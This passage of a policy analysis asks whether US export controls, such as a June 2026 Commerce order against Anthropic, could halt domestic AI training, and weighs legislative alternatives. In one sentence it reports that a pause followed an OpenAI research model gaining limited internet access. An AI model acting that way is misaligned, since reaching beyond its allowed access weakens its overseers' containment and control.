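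Excessive caution is more likely to cause a halt. In the 1990s some companies removed encryption features that the export rules allowed, and Anthropic cut off Americans whom the June order didn't cover. A company could likewise suspend the whole run because its lawyers feared that an American engineer would disclose controlled information to a foreign colleague. But it would have less excuse than Anthropic did in June, because it can tell which of its own employees the rules cover.

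A company might also stop as part of a bargain. Officials could offer to license its foreign researchers, or not to restrict its foreign sales, if it agreed not to start a larger run for a year. ZTE accepted a comparable bargain to get its denial order lifted. Each American developer would find the terms easier to accept if all the others accepted them too, because it would not fall behind its domestic rivals.

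### Whether fear alone could stop training

Some observers think the government's power over frontier AI is already close to absolute, because no company will risk defying it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and chose an export order knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. On this view, the legal limits hardly matter, because the administration can get what it wants by restricting foreigners' access if the company can't separate them from Americans.

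The argument fits the June order well. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model before they sent the letter, which makes the claim about their intentions plausible, though they may simply have used the quickest tool. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. This uncertainty adds to officials' power, because a company that can't tell what is safe will avoid more than it has to.

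But these examples all concern release. Withdrawing Fable 5 was the only practical way for Anthropic to obey immediately. A company can obey a letter about weights and know-how while its exempt staff keep training models, so training would stop only if the company gave up far more than the letter demanded. Companies have a great deal to lose by doing that, especially if they think a rival might keep training.

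OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. From September 20 to October 1 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can briefly stop training and then resume, and they might make an official request for a pause easier to accept. But they are not evidence that export law can compel a pause, or that a company would accept one lasting six months.

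### Whether the power ends at release

The opposite view is that export controls can take a model off the market but have little effect on how companies build it. According to Tech Policy Press, the leading American developers keep their models, weights and training data in the United States.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that opposed the June order, goes further and says that export controls work only "where physical chokepoints exist". Officials can track a chip by its serial number, but they can't track software that way. The June order doesn't fit that argument well, because it took two models offline within hours with no physical inventory to track. It could do so because one company held both models on servers it controlled, and closed models are easy to restrict as long as their developer keeps them closed.

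The claim that training escapes the controls is closer to the truth, but it overlooks the staff. Commerce can damage either training or release, depending on what it writes in the letter. A letter limited to weights would slow training while leaving release mostly alone, roughly the reverse of what happened in June. In the example, Commerce delayed the next training run by more than a month without taking anything away from the public.

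### The case for going to Congress

LawAI's 2024 memorandum found existing law insufficient for full federal oversight. LawAI also predicted that the government would probably find new uses for export controls on AI "in the near future", and the June order was one. LawAI was less accurate about the legal dispute. It expected the First Amendment to be the main difficulty because it had in mind an order that forbade a developer to publish a dangerous model. Commerce instead restricted a private online service, and the dispute was mostly about whether anyone had exported anything.

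The memorandum's answer on training looks stronger after June 2026. Commerce made about as aggressive a use of an export letter as LawAI had imagined, and nothing it published restricted training. The other laws in the memorandum come closer to domestic training in some respects, but each has a serious weakness:

- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or seize certain electronic devices in a national emergency. LawAI thinks the wording could arguably cover data centers, but no president has ever used the power, and courts might not accept that reading.
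- The Federal Trade Commission has reached settlements that required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. That affects weights at home, but only after a company has broken consumer protection law.
- The government can attach safety conditions to federal contracts, which a developer can avoid by giving up the contracts.
- The Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements, with protection from antitrust suits, once the President approves them. LawAI suggests that they could agree to pause training or to limit how fast their runs grow.

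The last of these would be the most useful for an actual pause, provided the Act was in force. It would let competitors stop together, which antitrust law might otherwise make them afraid to do, but only if they were willing to stop.

A statute could regulate training itself, as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would by pausing advanced AI development. Most people who called for legislation after June wanted something narrower. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for deciding when officials may restrict a model. In an essay published days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model that outside tests show is unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against political favoritism.

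In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner proposes that any power to restrict a model come with mandatory disclosure, and possibly with a way for Congress to overrule the President by a vote. He describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Neither Amodei's proposal nor Conner's would clearly let the government stop a training run. Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, and even then constitutional limits would apply. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models with published weights.

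### Whether a halt by export letter would be an abuse

Congress wrote ECRA to keep American technology from foreigners who might use it against the United States. Officials who sent a letter to stop Americans from training models would be using the foreigners on their staff as a pretext. Transformer made a similar complaint about the June order, calling it the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. A second Transformer article, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, describes export control as "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

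Secrecy makes abuse easier to commit and harder to prove. Conner imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but denies access to the Democratic National Committee. An administration could show similar favoritism in training by licensing one company's foreign researchers and refusing another's. A letter to every developer would raise less suspicion of favoritism than the June letter to Anthropic alone, as long as officials judged every application the same way.

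Defenders of a broad control can reply, with some force, that theft and espionage are foreign threats and that nobody can take weights back from a country that has them. Hoefer says officials could control a model only if it would let an adversary do much more than other available models would, or they could control any model with a sensitive ability. He thinks the second approach is easier to run but could cover nearly every frontier model. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is simpler still and has a similar fault, as the debate over the 2025 rule showed.

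Officials who feared espionage could treat a British researcher differently from one with ties to Chinese intelligence, and could approve companies with good security. In the example they refuse everyone, which looks much more like an attempt to slow the companies down than protection against foreign threats. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes the government's use of such blunt tools to its having neither a standard process for judging frontier models nor proportionate remedies. Misusing export law would be no more lawful for that reason, though it would be easier to understand.

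### Work abroad and models kept inside

An attempt to halt training in the United States would give companies a reason to train elsewhere. They could ship chips abroad fairly easily, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts reported shipments to American-headquartered companies, even in Brazil. But they would need a license to export model weights and know-how. Without one, a company that moved training to Brazil would have to start over with published methods and whatever its staff there already knew.

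Foreign researchers would find it easier to move. A letter addressed to a company would not obviously bind someone who had left it, and an engineer who went home to Toronto would take years of experience along. The general export rules would still apply to secrets from the old job, but officials would have trouble finding out what the engineer told a new employer. A control meant to keep know-how in the country could therefore send some of it abroad.

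Foreign rivals might gain customers as well. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its own model as free of export control risk. The companies can't have built these models in response to an order only days old, but they quickly used it to advertise them. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, and they stress how cheap the models are, so the order probably strengthened a trend that low prices had started.

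Companies that kept training might keep more of the results to themselves. An American employee can use a new model inside the company without a license, while a public release could prompt another letter. A developer could use its best model only for internal research and sell customers an older one. It would give up revenue but make its staff more productive. Outside researchers would have fewer chances to find the model's faults, and the public would know less about what the company had built. This would be a poor result if a halt was meant to reduce the danger from powerful AI, because the most capable models would still exist, with less outside scrutiny.

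### Losing foreign researchers

The harm to recruitment could begin before Commerce sent any letter. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed immigration policy among the risks to its business in October. Rahman reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that the government might single out its staff for visa action because of the company's positions on AI policy. Companies list many risks that never materialize, so the filing is weak evidence of what officials intend. But the warning could still deter a researcher choosing between San Francisco and London.

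According to Just Security, officials considered barring foreign staff from frontier models but left the idea out of the June executive order because industry objected. In a memorandum issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, the president directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by vetting personnel. Vetting would address espionage more directly than refusing to license anyone and would let most foreign researchers keep working, but it would do almost nothing to slow training.
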